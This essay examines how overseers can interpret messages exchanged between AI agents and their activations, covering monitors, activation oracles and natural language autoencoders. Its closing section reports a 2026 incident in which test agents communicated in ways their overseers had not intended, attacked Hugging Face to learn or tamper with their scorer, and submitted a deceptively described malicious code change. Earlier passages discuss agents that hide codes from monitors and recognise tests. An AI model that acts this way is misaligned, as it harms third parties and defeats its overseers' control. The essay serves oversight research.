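These differences suggest that an overseer may assert whatever follows from every adequate translation, but must also state which rival translations remain. Lewis similarly allowed that we may attribute to Karl only what the best interpretations agree on.

Suppose an overseer builds a monitor to detect red circles, which sounds an alarm whenever the sender sends "ax". Reassigning reference doesn't affect the monitor. Even if "ax" means that the target's twin is a blue circle, the alarm still sounds in exactly the rounds where the target is a red circle.

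Now suppose that all red objects in training were large and all blue ones small. After training, the sender sees 100 circles: 40 large red, 10 small red, 40 small blue and 10 large blue. The monitor's performance depends on what "a" meant:

| If "a" means | Alarms | Red circles detected (of 50) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| large | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| red and large | 40 | 40 | 0 |
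| red or large | 60 | 50 | 10 |

Without further tests, the overseer may claim that the monitor will detect at least 40 of the 50 red circles and give at most 10 false alarms, because this holds on all four readings. To claim more, the overseer has to show the frozen sender a small red circle. If it sends "ax", the only remaining readings of "a" are "red" and "red or large", and the monitor detects every red circle on both. The overseer can then claim that the monitor will detect all 50 red circles without settling what "a" means, but still has to mention that large blue circles may set off the alarm.

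The rule has a drawback when rival manuals differ on which messages are true. If "ax" is a report on past objects under one manual and a forecast under another, the overseer has to give two totals for false messages, perhaps none under the first and 30 in 100 under the second, and leave readers to decide which matters for their purpose.

A stranger manual could make the rule useless. Suppose "ax" means "red circle" until the end of this year and "blue circle" afterwards. This manual fits every observation so far, so if it counts as adequate, the overseer can't claim to know even what the receiver will do in January. We have good reason to exclude it for the sample protocol, because neither network receives the date and their weights are frozen. That reason may not apply to an agent that can look at a calendar, and a developer who worries about behaviour that begins on a certain date should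 test for it. In either case, the overseer needs to say which kinds of manual they are considering and why.

### Translations nobody has thought of

One might object that nobody ever knows the full set of adequate translations. An overseer who has tested "red" against "large" may never have considered "shiny". The claim that every adequate translation agrees would then be true only of the translations the overseer has considered.

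The overseer can support some claims without a list of possible translations. Suppose the overseer predicts the receiver's pick in 300 randomly chosen rounds and is right every time. If the true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of this would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Any adequate translation, including one nobody has formulated, has to fit those results. The same method works for predicting the receiver's picks when messages are replaced at random. However, it covers only rounds like the ones in the test, and provides almost no evidence about a message that occurs once in a million rounds.

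Claims about new situations and intentions do depend on the list of translations, but publishing the list lets other people add to it. Adding a rival translation can remove claims from the set that all translations support but can never add any, so an incomplete list leads an overseer to claim too much. Critics can challenge a claim by finding one more translation that fits the evidence and contradicts the claim.

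I think this answers the objection for ordinary protocols but not for agents that benefit from misleading the overseer. Such agents may be using a code because nobody has thought of it, and if they can recognise a test, random testing won't reveal the code either. The overseer should then say that the claim assumes the agents behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere.

### Two analysts and one model

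Declaring the options matters in practice because different analysts can reach different conclusions about the same network. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to describe the general logic of their systems, which a provider might do by finding a circuit that performs the system's task. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether a second competent analyst with the same model and software would submit a compatible description.

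The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was the earlier one about John, Mary and the drink. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst must make, including how to search for the circuit, how to disable the rest of the network and how to score the result. Every option came from published software, and Mahale fixed the plan before running the main experiment. A simple program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers contribute most and how widely the circuit is spread. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a statement.

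If a share *p* of the combinations leads to each statement, the chance that two combinations picked at random lead to different ones is approximately:

F = 1 − Σ p²

The result was 73.2%. The most common statement, with 41.1% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour to a widely spread circuit in the early layers. The second most common, with 28.5%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Mahale proposes that nobody should submit a statement unless the most common one accounts for at least an agreed share of defensible analyses, such as 80%, and 41.1% is well below that.

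The scoring method was the most influential single choice, but standardising it reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. Leaving size out of the statement and comparing circuits of the same size reduced it to 27.1%.

Mahale tested whether the conflicting statements described one mechanism in two ways, as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe one temperature. The test compared which examples each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of examples, but their success rates would produce almost all of that agreement by chance, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

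But the 73.2% probably exaggerates the disagreement among adequate explanations. A third of the circuits kept only 10 of the network's 32,491 connections, and circuits that small were right on only about half the examples. An overseer could reasonably refuse to count them as explanations of what the model does. All the circuits with 5,000 connections or more led to the same statement, but random selections of that size did too, so the agreement among these circuits is no evidence about the model. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on a second model but hadn't yet run it.

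Mahale's rule is more permissive than one requiring every adequate translation to agree. Under an 80% threshold, a provider could submit a statement that a fifth of the analyses contradict, and readers would need to know what those analyses found. But declaring the range of choices and justifying each option is a useful first step. Even this range was incomplete, since the software lacked at least one defensible method. Mahale therefore calls the measured disagreement a lower bound. That isn't quite right, because adding analyses would reduce the disagreement if most of them gave the most common statement.

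### Asking a model about activations

Some recent tools use a language model as the interpreter. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced LatentQA, a task in which a model answers questions in ordinary English about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer a wide range of such questions. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. An investigator runs the original model on a text, records its activations, and inserts them into the oracle's prompt together with a question such as "Is this statement true?"

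The training used about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a model had received or yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, it had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. The trainers already knew the right answer for every example.

To test whether an oracle could report something that wasn't in the text, Karvonen and colleagues used models that had learned to keep secrets. Twenty models each gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. The oracle did better with activations from a single position. Other models followed an instruction hidden in code without revealing it. For these, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%.

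A correct answer in these tests is good evidence about the model, because the prompt doesn't contain the secret. But the oracle was wrong about the secret word roughly four times in five, and nothing indicated which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of measuring confidence. Having the oracle write down a number was useless. When the investigator could list the possible words in advance, the best method was to have the oracle score each of them. Otherwise, the best guide was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. Both methods have limits that a translator will recognise. The list omits any word that nobody thought of, and an oracle with a consistent bias will repeat the same wrong answer across samples.

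The design also discards some information. If *v* is an activation and *h* is the oracle's own internal state at the position where the investigator inserts it, the new state is:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*, so the oracle receives only the activation's direction. The vectors (0.6, 0.4) and (6, 4) would give it the same input. If a sender encoded its confidence in a vector's length, this kind of oracle couldn't report that confidence.

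### Whose description is it?

An oracle's answer may be true and still reflect the oracle's own inference. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. Suppose an overseer asks what a customer-service agent thinks of a customer, and the oracle answers that the customer is angry. If the oracle can reconstruct the customer's email from the agent's activations, it may have inferred her anger from the email, whether or not the agent did.

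A simple control is to give the describing model the text without the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) used this control and found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations contained nothing the describer could not get from the text. An investigator can also swap in activations from an unrelated text, like the swapped caches discussed earlier, and see whether the answer changes.

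An oracle can also fail in the opposite way, by not mentioning something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in the activations and whether an oracle can put it into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention deception, an overseer can't conclude that there is none.

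The wording of a question can also impose an interpretation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the experimenters asked an oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They also reversed the two options to offset a bias towards whichever came last. But both options attribute a belief to the model, and when the prompt requires a one-word answer, the oracle cannot report that the activations contain no such belief.

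The trainer's choice of labels causes a further problem for a code without any human history. Suppose someone trains an oracle to describe the sample sender's activations, and all the red objects are large. The oracle will answer "red" or "large" depending on which label the trainer gave those objects, and either oracle will be right every time on familiar objects. Each has learned its trainer's translation manual, so its fluent English is no evidence for that manual over the other.

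### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need labelled answers for its main training. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation *h* in English. A second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the description typically consists of four or five short fragments. Training adjusts both models to make the rebuilt activation point in the same direction as the original, as measured by:

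cos( reconstructor( verbalizer(*h*) ), *h* )

This resembles back-translation and has the same weakness, since a consistent mistranslation would get a perfect score if the reconstructor had learned to undo it. Wholesale mistranslation is unlikely in practice because, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes, both models first learn from descriptions that another model wrote. Smaller errors are harder to rule out. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the method's developers warned that nothing in the training objective forces a description to be faithful.

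*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a scoring model could tell the true description of an activation from wrong ones. For each of 40 conversations, the model compared the true description with eight descriptions of other activations, and it preferred the true one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent copies of the true description with one, two or four false claims, the model preferred the true description in only 56% to 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

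The second result matters more to an overseer. A description might mention an angry customer, a deadline and a plan to conceal a refund. The customer and the deadline could be enough to identify the activation, even if the activation contained nothing about concealment.

A description can also score well by copying the source text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examined a version that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. Its descriptions contained, on average, 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens, without a description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this system. Much of the system's score could therefore come from repeating the text. According to the paper, this isn't a major problem at present because the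 system did well on its other evaluations.

Better checks examine the claims one at a time. *Understanding Confabulation* measures what someone can predict from a description without seeing the source, then separately checks whether the source supports each claim. Like probes, these checks can show that an activation carries certain information, but they can't show that the model uses that information, or that an agent receiving the activation as a message does.

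### What did the agents want?

The hardest of the five claims came up in an investigation in August 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written.

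The agents wrote to one another in compressed English, full of abbreviations and conventions they invented as they went along. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. They also read selected passages themselves.

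Even single words were hard to interpret. The investigators first took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in a joint project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. By then they had a nearly complete set of transcripts and could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them. This was ordinary underdetermination, which more evidence resolved. Other phrases remained obscure, including "binding the forge", which METR says it doesn't understand. The agents often seemed to understand messages that gave an outsider too little context, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

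To study motives, the investigators had the analysis model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Apparent motive | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
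| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also assigned each agent a primary motive, which was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" understanding the scorer rather than by stealing answers. But it also said that the two motives were often ambiguous and that the investigators hadn't had time to check the classifications carefully.

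An agent that opens a record of someone else's attempt might want to copy the solution or to learn how the scorer judged it. METR had reason to favour the second reading because many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution. This is a Davidsonian argument, since it uses what the agents apparently believed to work out what they wanted. It doesn't rule out mixed motives, and the table suggests that most of the agents had them.

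On either reading, the agents were looking for information to help them get a passing score, and METR found that many recognised the attack as outside their task. An overseer could claim this much without choosing a primary motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter account by one of the investigators, reports that the most common reason was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. That fits the counts but omits the warning about ambiguity.

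METR also warned that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, which might give an "overly charitable picture". In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the model's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

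Something similar happened with the word "suspicious". An agent preferred one method because it would look less suspicious, and the analysis model interpreted this as referring to an automated filter, not a person. METR lists the case among its examples of possible attempts to avoid detection by people, and gives the filter reading in a footnote. It found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people, but added that its searches couldn't rule out clearer cases.

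The investigators could do little to separate such readings by experiment. OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't run it to test, for example, whether it still sought solutions that revealed nothing about the scorer. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of what the agents would have done in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation should answer that question.

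The investigators could have had a second model read the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR acknowledged that it couldn't exclude deliberate deception in the analysis. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* asked whether METR could have used another company's model. If an unrelated model had attributed the same motives to the agents, METR could have been more confident that those findings didn't come from one model's bias toward the agents, though both models might still have accepted the agents' stated reasons too readily.
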